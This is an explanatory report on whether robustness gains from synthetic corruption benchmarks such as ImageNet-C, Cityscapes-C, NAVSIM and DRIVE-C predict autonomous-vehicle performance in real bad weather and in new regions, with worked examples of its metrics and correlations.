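# Whether simulated robustness gains carry over to autonomous vehicles in new regions

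## What changes when an autonomous vehicle moves to a new region?

An autonomous vehicle drives itself for at least part of a journey. Its software learns much of this ability from recordings of earlier drives, which developers often make in only a few cities and with one arrangement of sensors. When the vehicle drives elsewhere, the data from its sensors differ from the data it learned from, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

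Researchers study robustness to shifted conditions mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test data with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use synthetic corruptions, which are artificial noise, blur or fog added to recorded sensor data, and others run the software in a simulator. A robustness gain is an increase in a model's score under shifted conditions that results from a change to its training or design. Whether such a gain carries over to a real vehicle in an unfamiliar city depends on how the vehicle works and what the scores measure.

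### From camera frame to steering wheel

At a crossing in Las Vegas, an autonomous vehicle's sensing stage delivers a camera frame together with the car's other sensor data from that moment. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced a widely used driving benchmark of the same name, uses data from a car with eight cameras and five lidars, which are laser scanners that measure distance. Perception turns the pixels and laser points into a description of the scene that includes a pedestrian near the kerb, a van ahead and the edge of the road. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian and the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path, usually a series of future positions, and control converts that path into steering and acceleration.

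A modular system keeps these stages as separate programs, so an engineer can inspect each one's output. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes this classical design as reliable but prone to compounding errors. If the perception stage misses the van, the prediction stage can't forecast its movement and the planning stage can't plan around it.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. A shared "backbone" compresses the images into a set of numbers, and a planning head computes a path from them. Some models also learn side tasks, such as drawing a map of the road. If the backbone has learned the peculiarities of one city, the planner will still rely on them in a new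 region, and there may be no intermediate output in which an engineer would notice the problem.

Developers also restrict where and when a vehicle may drive itself, and these restrictions make up its operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions for which the system was designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle testing, gives two examples: a low-speed shuttle on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system for four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a driver.

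An operational design domain (ODD) is a description in words, so two cities can both fit "urban roads, dry, daylight" and still give a trained network quite different inputs. Extending the ODD to a second city therefore needs its own evidence. A new UN regulation requires manufacturers to supply such evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, 2026).

### Five kinds of change

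The most visible changes are in appearance and weather. Mallak and Maalouf give the example of a model trained only on summer data and then used in the first snow of the season.

Sensors can change too, since an operator may enter a new market with a different car. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) reports that the cars used to collect nuScenes, another common research dataset, had six cameras, one lidar and five radars. NAVSIM has eight cameras and five lidars, and the position of each sensor can also differ between cars. Researchers call these changes sensor shift, a term that also covers dirty lenses and failed sensors.

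The other three kinds come with the place itself and together make up geographic shift. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the recordings that NAVSIM later reused, has a good example of each from its four cities:

- Road layout and signs: some Las Vegas intersections have up to eight parallel lanes in each direction.
- Traffic rules: Singapore drives on the left, while Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas drive on the right.
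- Road-user behaviour: Boston drivers love to double park, and Pittsburgh has its own custom about who goes first in a left turn.

A real move combines these changes. Going from Boston to Singapore changes the side of the road cars drive on, the street layout and the look of the streets, so a drop in score between the two cities cannot by itself be attributed to any one of them.

An image filter can imitate only some of the changes on this list. It alters the pixels but not the correct answer. If researchers add artificial fog to a Boston frame, the pedestrian is still in the same spot and the recorded human path is still a good one. Synthetic tests are therefore inexpensive, because researchers can reuse the old labels. Filters work well for darkness, blur, haze, rain streaks and some sensor faults, such as a noisy image or a camera that has gone black. They work poorly for a camera mounted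 in a new position, which would show surfaces that the original camera never captured. Filters also imitate weather only partly, since real snow lengthens braking distances and makes other drivers slow down.

Differences in road layout, traffic rules and local behaviour change how the vehicle should drive. Blurring images of a Boston street can't simulate driving on the left. Mirroring them comes closest, but it reverses the lettering on every sign, and the researcher has to mirror the recorded path as well. Local customs are even harder to simulate by altering images, because a custom about left turns, for example, plays out over several seconds and leaves little trace in any one frame.

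### From a test score to fewer crashes

Concluding that a higher benchmark score means a safer vehicle in a new region requires four steps, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. A higher synthetic score means better perception under real shift. This fails if artificial fog damages the image differently from real fog, so that the model learns to see through the wrong thing.
2. Better perception means better plans. A model might detect more parked cars, all of them far from any path the vehicle would take.
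3. Better plans on recorded scenes mean better driving once the vehicle acts on them. Small errors that look harmless in a single plan can add up.
4. Better driving in a test means fewer crashes in the region. Crash rates also depend on local traffic, on the speeds the operator allows, and on what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD.

People often merge three claims: that models rank similarly on synthetic and real tests, that raising one model's synthetic score raises its real score, and that a better model score makes the vehicle safer.

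Evidence that models rank the same way in artificial and real fog is useful for choosing between them, but it is weak evidence that training on artificial fog improves performance in real fog. In an invented example, model A scores 60 in artificial fog and 55 in real fog, while model B scores 50 and 45. Both tests rank A higher, perhaps because A is better in every condition. If a developer then trains B on artificial fog until its score there reaches 62, the earlier agreement does not show that its real-fog score will rise from 45, since B may have learned only the texture of the filter. Even if B does improve in real fog, the vehicle is safer only if its planner uses the improvement and the operator does not respond by raising speeds.

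### What the scores measure

Two of the common metrics measure perception. Researchers use mean intersection over union (mIoU) when a model labels every pixel, or every patch of a map, with a class such as road or pavement. For each class, they divide the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the total area that either covers. If the true road fills 100 patches and the model marks 100, 80 of them correctly, the two together cover 120 patches and the result is 80/120, or 0.67. The mIoU is the average of these results over all classes.

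Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects. The detector gives each object it reports a confidence score. Accepting less confident reports finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually lets in more false alarms (lower precision). Average precision is precision averaged over the whole range of recall, so a detector that finds every object with no false alarms scores 1. Benchmarks differ in how closely a detection must match the real object to count.

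The oldest planning metric is L2 path error, the straight-line distance in metres between the planned positions and those of the human driver in the recording. Naeinian and colleagues average it over positions taken every half second for three seconds. They also report the collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that run into something.

L2 error is a poor guide to how well a car drives anywhere, let alone in a new city. A plan that safely passes a parked van gets a large error if the human happened to wait behind the van. *NAVSIM* reports that about 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve trivial straight driving, and that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art L2 error on nuScenes.

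The PDM score (PDMS) was the response. NAVSIM simulates each planned path for four seconds and computes:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 1 for a clean run, 0.5 for hitting a static object and 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Some collisions do not count, for example when the car is standing still.
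- DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 1 if the car stays on the road surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely have covered.
- TTC, time to collision, falls from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car, carrying on at the same speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
- C, comfort, compares acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) with fixed limits.

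If a car turns right without hitting anything, keeps its distance, drives smoothly and covers 90% of the reference distance, the weighted average of its progress, distance and smoothness terms is (5 × (0.9 + 1) + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.958. The scene scores 95.8 as long as the car stays on the road. If it cuts the corner over the kerb, drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0 and the scene scores 0, however good the other terms are. A slight kerb strike therefore scores the same as a plan that leads deep into a car park.

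*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) compared models that had and had not seen the test locations during training, and traced most of the difference between them to scenes that scored zero. Road exits were a leading cause of these zeros. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the formula holds only for individual scenes, not for averages across scenes. If one scene is perfect and another includes both a collision with a pedestrian and a road exit, the average score is 50, but putting the averaged terms into the formula gives 25 at most.

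*NAVSIM* scores the human drivers in its test recordings at 94.8, the best end-to-end models it tested at 84.0, and a car that just holds its speed and heading at 20.6. A later survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists many methods around 90 or 91 and one at 94.9, but cautions that small differences in this range are hard to interpret. Matching the human score does not show that a car would crash as rarely as a human driver, because each scene lasts only four seconds.

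PDMS also leaves out traffic lights, stop signs and driving direction. *ReactDrive* (2026) reports driving direction as a separate number. A plan that keeps to the wrong side of a Singapore street therefore loses points only if it also leads to a collision, a close approach or poor progress. PDMS is less able to detect a change in traffic rules than any of the other four kinds of change.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

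In open-loop evaluation, researchers compare a planned path with the recorded human path without carrying out the plan. In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions change what it sees next. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) runs one trained planner from the same starting scene in both ways and gets different results.

Suppose a planner steers 20 centimetres too far to the right. In an open-loop test, the next frame still comes from the recorded human drive, in the middle of the lane, so the mistake has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the road from 20 centimetres off centre. If the training data held few such views, the planner may drift further, and only the closed-loop test would show that drift.

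NAVSIM lies between the two. The model sees the recorded sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simulated controller then steers the car along that path, while all other road users move as they did in the recording, even if the car is now in their way. *NAVSIM* calls this a "middle ground", but the post-training survey classes the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, which seems the better description.

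Other papers, including *FlowR2A* (2026) and one by Naeinian and colleagues, call it closed-loop. The label presumably comes from the simulated controller, which corrects itself as the car moves, although the planner being tested does not. Readers should check whether a "closed-loop" result on NAVSIM refers to the controller or the planner. The second version of the benchmark, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is closer to closed-loop testing of the planner because it adds a second stage, in which the model plans again from synthetic views near where its first plan ended.

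PDMS tracks closed-loop results better than distance from the human path (L2 error) does. *NAVSIM* found this across 151 planners, but those planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the comparison left out perception errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores of end-to-end methods with their results in a closed-loop simulator. L2 error had no significant rank correlation with the driving score (−0.36), while PDMS had a strong one (0.90). The PDMS correlation is based on eight methods and compares rankings across models, so it cannot show that raising one model's PDMS would make that model drive better.

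## How do synthetic benchmarks measure robustness?

To measure robustness with a corruption benchmark, researchers damage the recordings in a labelled dataset in controlled ways, run a trained model on them, score its output against the original labels and average the scores. Only the damage differs between the clean and corrupted tests, so any drop in the score comes from the damage. A drop between Boston and Singapore can't be traced to a single cause in this way, because the cities differ in more than one respect.

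### From photographs to street scenes

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design later benchmarks followed. Hendrycks and Dietterich took test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects and four digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every image. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly.

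Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three object-detection datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, had an average precision of 36.4 out of 100 on clean Cityscapes images but averaged 12.2, a third of that score, on the corrupted versions, known as Cityscapes-C. On Pascal VOC, which has simpler photographs and a looser matching rule, it kept 60% of its clean score.

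The severity levels have no physical unit, so fog at severity 3 does not correspond to a visibility in metres. Michaelis and colleagues found that the size of the change to the pixels is a poor guide to the harm. Their fog alters almost the whole image but leaves local structure intact, while impulse noise ruins detection by altering a few pixels. Fog and noise at severity 3 are therefore not equally harmful.

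### Simulating fog and damaging lidar scans

The ImageNet-C fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph, which takes no account of distance. Fog simulators for driving data usually do, with a formula like this one:

I′ = I × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−β × d)

Foggy Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues also used, simulates fog by blending each pixel's clear-weather colour with the colour of the fog, based on the fog's density (β) and the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The dataset has three densities, the thickest with β = 0.02 per metre. In that fog, a car 20 metres away keeps 67% of its own colour and a car 100 metres away keeps 14%. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7 on the dataset. Michaelis and colleagues count it among "natural" distortions, although the fog is computer-generated.

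Lidar data need different treatment, because a scan is a list of points, each with a position and an echo strength. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, wrote eight corruptions for such scans, at three severities. In their fog, the echo from an object at distance r weakens by a factor of exp(−2αr), where α describes how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters light. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. If the fog itself would return a stronger echo than the object, the simulator moves the point to a position in the fog. Several of the other corruptions are simpler:

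- Missing beams: delete every point from a random set of laser beams, as if dust or insects covered part of the sensor.
- Crosstalk: scatter a share of the points with large random offsets, as pulses from another car's lidar might.
- Incomplete echo: delete a share of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, since dark surfaces reflect poorly, but leave the labelled boxes in place.
- Cross-sensor: drop whole beams and thin out the rest, to imitate a lidar with lower resolution. The imitation lidar still sits in the same place on the same car.

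Systems that combine cameras and lidar are also vulnerable when the two sensors' data don't match in position or time. Benchmarks for these systems therefore add misalignment by shifting one sensor's data in space or pairing it with data from a different moment.

### Benchmarks for 3D detection

Much of the current work tests 3D object detection, in which a model places a box around each object in space. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how researchers applied a set of 27 camera and lidar corruptions to three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

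The first two were still in use in September 2026, when Song, Liu and colleagues tested a new camera-lidar detector on them in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). Their comparison on nuScenes-C includes an older detector, RoboFusion, which scored 69.9 on clean data and between 67 and 68 in every kind of simulated weather, but 40.9 when the camera and lidar data came from different moments. An average over all the corruptions would hide that drop.

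Other benchmarks are designed for particular sensors. RoboBEV applies eight camera corruptions to models that combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) corrupts both the camera and the lidar data of nuScenes.

Scores from different papers are easy to misread. Kong and colleagues also named their corrupted datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but theirs contain eight lidar corruptions, not the 27. Some papers report only a selection of the 27. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for example, uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight. A detector with RoboFusion's weakness would score very well on those three.

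### DRIVE-C and its health index

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) damages driving videos and gives each damaged clip a health score. It starts from ten clips of about four seconds each, which Aher filmed from inside a car in Michigan on two days in April 2026. Applying 12 corruptions to each clip at five severities produces 600 damaged clips. The corruptions are fog, rain, snow, glare, motion blur, defocus blur, lens occlusion, low light, sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and JPEG compression.

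The health score, called the Global Sensor Health Index, runs from 0 to 1. Its formula comes from a companion paper, *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026):

health = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × …

Here s is the severity of each corruption, from 0 to 1, and w is a fixed weight for how dangerous Aher judges that corruption to be. At DRIVE-C's top severity of 0.75, the companion paper's weights give a health of 0.12 for motion blur (w = 1.54) and 0.35 for JPEG compression (w = 0.76).

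The index is calculated without a detector or planner, so it measures how much damage Aher applied, not how that damage affected either system's performance. The formula guarantees that the index falls steadily as severity rises, though Aher presents this fall as a sign that the index is well ordered. In the companion paper, Aher compared a network's estimate of the index with an object detector's accuracy. The correlation was 0.99 for rain, 0.25 for lens occlusion and −0.91 for defocus blur.

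DRIVE-C also includes a baseline network that estimates the index from the video frames alone. Its estimates correlate well with the assigned index for underexposure (r = 0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but not for JPEG compression (0.09) or sensor noise (−0.16). As noise increased from the lowest severity to the middle one, the average health estimate rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

Aher attributes the failures to corruptions that are "perceptually subtle". This is plausible because noise and compression mostly alter fine detail, whereas underexposure darkens the whole frame and motion blur smears every edge, so even a coarse view of the image shows how severe those two are.

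The set-up may also have removed some of that detail. DRIVE-C stores its clips as compressed video, which tends to smooth out noise and leaves compression artifacts on the clean clips too. The baseline may also shrink its input. The companion paper reports timings for a similar network on 224 × 224 pixel images, and shrinking a frame that far averages away much of the noise. Both explanations are conjecture.

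The good result for underexposure may also be misleading. The baseline scored one undamaged night clip at 0.15, so it may be treating dark frames as damaged.

### One gain, three numbers

A researcher can summarize scores on corrupted inputs by averaging them, dividing that average by the score on clean inputs, or reporting the worst score. In the invented example below, a developer tries two changes, A and B, to the same detector's training.

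| | Clean | Fog | Blur | Noise | Mean corrupted score | Share of clean score kept | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 20 |
| A | 60 | 54 | 45 | 21 | 40 | 67% | 21 |
| B | 50 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 72% | 34 |

A improves the mean by 10 points and B by 6. B keeps a larger share of its clean score, partly because that score fell. On the worst corruption, B gains 14 points and A gains 1. A developer could truthfully advertise either change.

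The same reversal happened on Cityscapes-C. Michaelis and colleagues trained one detector only on stylised images (photographs repainted with the textures of paintings) and another on both stylised and ordinary images. Under corruption, the stylised-only detector kept more of its clean score (51.5% against 47.4%), but the other had the higher mean score (17.2 against 14.7), which their benchmark uses to rank models.

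Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred a different summary, the mean corruption error. It divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early image network, so that the hardest corruptions don't dominate the average. ResNet-50, a later network, made 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on this measure, but the improvement disappeared when the two researchers subtracted each network's errors on clean images.

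These averages give every corruption equal weight, but the corruptions may not be equally common in a new region. Camera noise is common in low light, so suppose that in a region with long, dark winters, noise makes up 60% of the difficult conditions, and fog and blur make up 20% each. A's weighted mean is then 32.4 and B's is 35.2, which reverses their ranking by mean. The published average is a poor basis for choosing a model for such a region, even if the filters are perfectly realistic.

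### How developers raise the score

Most robustness gains on these benchmarks come from changes to the training data. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation, or adding altered copies of the training images, a "dominant direction" in the field. One version, stylised training, repaints the images to change textures but keep shapes, so the model has to rely more on shape. When Michaelis and colleagues added stylised copies to the Cityscapes training images, the mean score on corrupted images rose from 12.2 to 17.2, while the score on clean images barely changed (36.4 to 36.3).

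Another method is to use a larger pretrained backbone. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the largest backbone that Michaelis and colleagues tried in Faster R-CNN raised the corrupted score from 18.2 to 23.4, a gain of about 5 points, similar to that from stylised training. The clean score also rose by 5 points, from 36.3 to 41.3, so the gap between clean and corrupted scores stayed at about 18 points.

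The larger backbone improved the detector overall but added little effective robustness, which is performance under shift beyond what the clean score would predict. The share of its clean score that the detector kept under corruption still rose from 50% to 57%, so that metric may overstate the larger model's robustness. Stylised training did add effective robustness, at least on these 15 corruptions.

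### When training filters resemble test filters

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether augmentation makes models robust in general or only to filters like those used in training. They first trained models on other alterations and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifting helped a great deal, but colour changes did not help. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur. A test may therefore not be independent of the training data even if the exact test filter is left out of training.

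To measure this overlap, they used the internal features of an image network to compute the distance between the average effect of a test corruption and the closest training alteration. Across 512 combinations of alterations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A little overlap was enough to keep errors low. When the training images were a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained it.

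Mintun and colleagues then built a second test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for an ordinary model. Two popular methods, Patch Gaussian and AugMix, had performed about equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix did much better on the new test. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut the error by 8.8 percentage points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new test. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, cut it by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new test. Every augmentation method they tried did worse on the new corruptions, while five models whose robustness came mainly from sources other than augmentation showed no consistent drop.

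Part of a typical gain is therefore specific to the benchmark, and its size depends on the method. These experiments tested photo classification, not driving, but the mechanism does not depend on what the photos show.

In an extreme case, Song and colleagues (2026) pretrained their detector's image network on driving images damaged with all of the benchmark's own corruption types, then tested the detector on those same types. In simulated rain on KITTI-C, average precision rose from 56.8 to 86.8. Some of that gain may come from the driving images rather than the corruptions, since the original network had not specialised in driving. The equivalent gain on nuScenes-C was under 3 points. Song and colleagues describe their pretraining openly, but they also call the test corruptions "out-of-distribution", which is inaccurate because the network had already trained on those types.

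Mintun and colleagues propose holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions until the final test, as researchers already do with images. They consider the four spare corruptions that come with ImageNet-C unsuitable because these look too much like the other 15. Overlap can be useful, though. If artificial fog looks enough like real fog, training on it should help on a foggy road, but only tests in real weather can establish this.

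### What the benchmarks hold fixed

Because these benchmarks reuse the original labels, all 75 damaged versions of a Cityscapes street have the same lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. DRIVE-C's 600 damaged clips show ten short drives in Michigan, none through a tunnel or a construction zone. Increasing the severity of the damage adds no new objects, so these clips can't be used to test whether a detector that has never encountered an auto-rickshaw would recognize one.

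## Do synthetic gains predict performance in real bad weather and darkness?

A fog filter is useful to a developer only if scores on the filtered images help predict scores in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) by scoring a range of models on filtered images and on photographs of real bad weather. Models that did well on one set usually did well on the other.

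Developers often also need to know whether training that raises a model's synthetic score will improve that model's performance in real weather. The relevant experiments found gains in real weather that were either small or hard to separate from a general improvement in the model.

### Filters compared with real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. All their models had trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The 26 combinations of architecture and backbone range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

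For the synthetic test, the researchers used the 15 corruptions of Cityscapes-C, but only at severity 3, because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the real-world test, they used ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), a set of street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They describe ACDC's regions and scenes as similar to those of Cityscapes.

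They then calculated Pearson correlations between the models' synthetic and real scores. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line prediction from the synthetic scores explains.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
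| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

A model's score on its worst corruption predicted the ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy "for relative analysis", meaning for comparing models. They add that researchers therefore do not need to "go into the wild" to collect images of bad conditions, but that goes too far given their own figures for fog and night.

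The brightness filter in ImageNet-C makes images lighter, which explains the night result. The study compared overexposed daytime streets with dark ones, so there was little reason to expect the scores to agree. None of the 15 filters imitates rain, so the study has no matched test for rain.

The fog results are harder to explain. The fog filter predicts real fog poorly, and the frost filter, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the scene, had a correlation with real fog almost twice as high. The fog filter ignores distance, which *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also contrasts with the fog models used in driving research. This might explain its poor result, but the frost filter ignores distance too.

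Part of the difference may be chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but treating the 26 combinations as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.04 to 0.65 for the fog correlation and 0.40 to 0.85 for the frost correlation. The intervals overlap and are probably too narrow, because many of the models share a backbone.

A filter also doesn't need to look realistic to predict well. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their artificial snow looks different from real snow to a human observer, yet it had the highest correlation of all. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, instead adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real weather. According to its documentation, this checks only appearance, not whether robustness rankings carry over.

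### Does the synthetic test add anything to the clean one?

A correlation of 0.759 could arise even if the filters had nothing in common with weather, because a better model may score higher on clean images, filtered images and real snow alike. Overall model quality would then be a confounder.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows how to separate a model's quality from its robustness. The study tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. In a hypothetical example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on both tests but loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

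Their solution is effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

A model's effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary models that gives the expected shifted accuracy for each standard accuracy. In an invented example, ordinary models with 80% on the standard test usually reach 68% on the shifted test, and those with 90% usually reach 79%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and one that scores 90% and 76% has −3.

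This calculation works only if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, which it often does. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, stretching both axes so that gains near 0% and 100% take up more room. In many settings the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99% of the variation across 790 models for small photographs with artificial fog, and 98% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

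The pattern did not hold for Gaussian noise or for tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on slides from the new hospital. None of these experiments used driving data, so researchers have to check whether street-scene models follow such a line.

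If they do follow one, both for filters and for real weather, then synthetic and real scores will correlate whether or not the filters resemble weather. A partial correlation removes the part that clean accuracy explains:

r(synthetic, real, given clean) = (r_sr − r_sc × r_rc) / √((1 − r_sc²) × (1 − r_rc²))

In this formula, r_sr is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, r_sc between synthetic and clean scores, and r_rc between real and clean scores. If clean scores correlated at 0.8 with both synthetic and real scores, the 0.759 would fall to (0.759 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.33, and synthetic scores would explain only 11% of the variation in real scores that clean scores don't explain. With clean correlations of 0.6 the result would be 0.62, and with 0.9 it would be −0.27. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the clean correlations, so we can't tell from their study how much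 of the 0.759 would remain after controlling for clean scores.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group at Mannheim, covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Its summary reports a strong positive correlation between clean scores and scores under the worst corruption for both tasks, but its segmentation discussion reports only "some correlation" and names DeepLabV3 as a model that generalizes poorly.

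In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them in real weather using ACDC. The scores below are average precision out of 100, with a loose matching rule.

| Detector | Clear daytime | ACDC average | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
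| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 50.9 | 75% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 50.1 | 75% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 43.7 | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 45.0 | 80% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 19.2 | 69% |

The two rankings differ by a single swap, and the correlation between the columns of scores is 0.99. This is partly because DETR is weak everywhere, but without DETR the correlation is still 0.90. Five detectors is a very small sample, and detection is a different task from segmentation. Even so, clean scores, which require no extra work, predicted performance in real bad weather at least as well here as any filter did in the Mannheim study.

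Synthetic scores can still help rank models. A developer choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know why one is better. But the corruption test adds nothing if the clean test gives the same ranking. It is useful when the ranking changes, as when Faster R-CNN overtook YOLOv8n in bad weather despite a lower clean score. Mahin and colleagues ran no synthetic tests, so their results don't show whether filters would have predicted that change.

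### From choosing a model to improving one

Taori and colleagues also tested whether models with more effective robustness to image corruptions had more of it on real photographs. They used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The correlation was 0.24, so effective robustness to corruptions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Most kinds of robustness training helped little or not at all on real shifts. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but in the best case it only reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

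They found that scores under the brightness and Gaussian blur filters were among the better predictors of how models would do on new photographs. But models trained with brightness changes or blur did not gain substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A filter can therefore be useful for comparing models even if training with it does little to make them more robust.

ImageNetV2 is a harsh test of synthetic gains because it contains ordinary photographs, and there is no reason to expect training on synthetic fog to help with them. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, a model trained with two kinds of altered images had 11.2 points of effective robustness. Altered training images can therefore help with some real changes, but tests on driving data are needed to show whether they help with bad weather on the road.

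Michaelis and colleagues ran one such test on the stylised training that had raised their detector's Cityscapes-C score. They trained the same type of detector on clear or daytime BDD100K images, with and without stylised copies, and tested it on real rain, snow and night images. The table also shows each gain as a share of the loss, meaning the drop in performance from clean to shifted conditions without stylised training.

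| Test | Without stylised copies | With stylised copies | Gain | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C (15 filters) | 12.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 21% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 42% |
| Real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | 0.4 | loss too small |

Performance rose by 5 points on the 15 filters but by 1 point or less in real conditions. This comparison partly exaggerates the gap, because the real conditions lowered performance less and so left less to recover. As a share of the performance lost, the gains in real snow and at night were between just over half and two-thirds of the gain on the filters. Simulated fog gave by far the most favorable result.

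The gains in real bad weather and darkness look like robustness and not just a better detector, since the score stayed at 30.0 on daytime images and slipped from 27.8 to 27.7 on clear-weather images. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic and natural corruptions is connected. Their results support a weak connection, but the evidence is thin. Each weather test had only 725 images, and the paper gives no margins of error, so a gain of 0.4 could be noise. Many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road, and the dataset had just 13 foggy validation images, too few to test performance in real fog. The Cityscapes and BDD100K results also come from separately trained detectors, so no single detector has both a measured synthetic gain and a measured real one.

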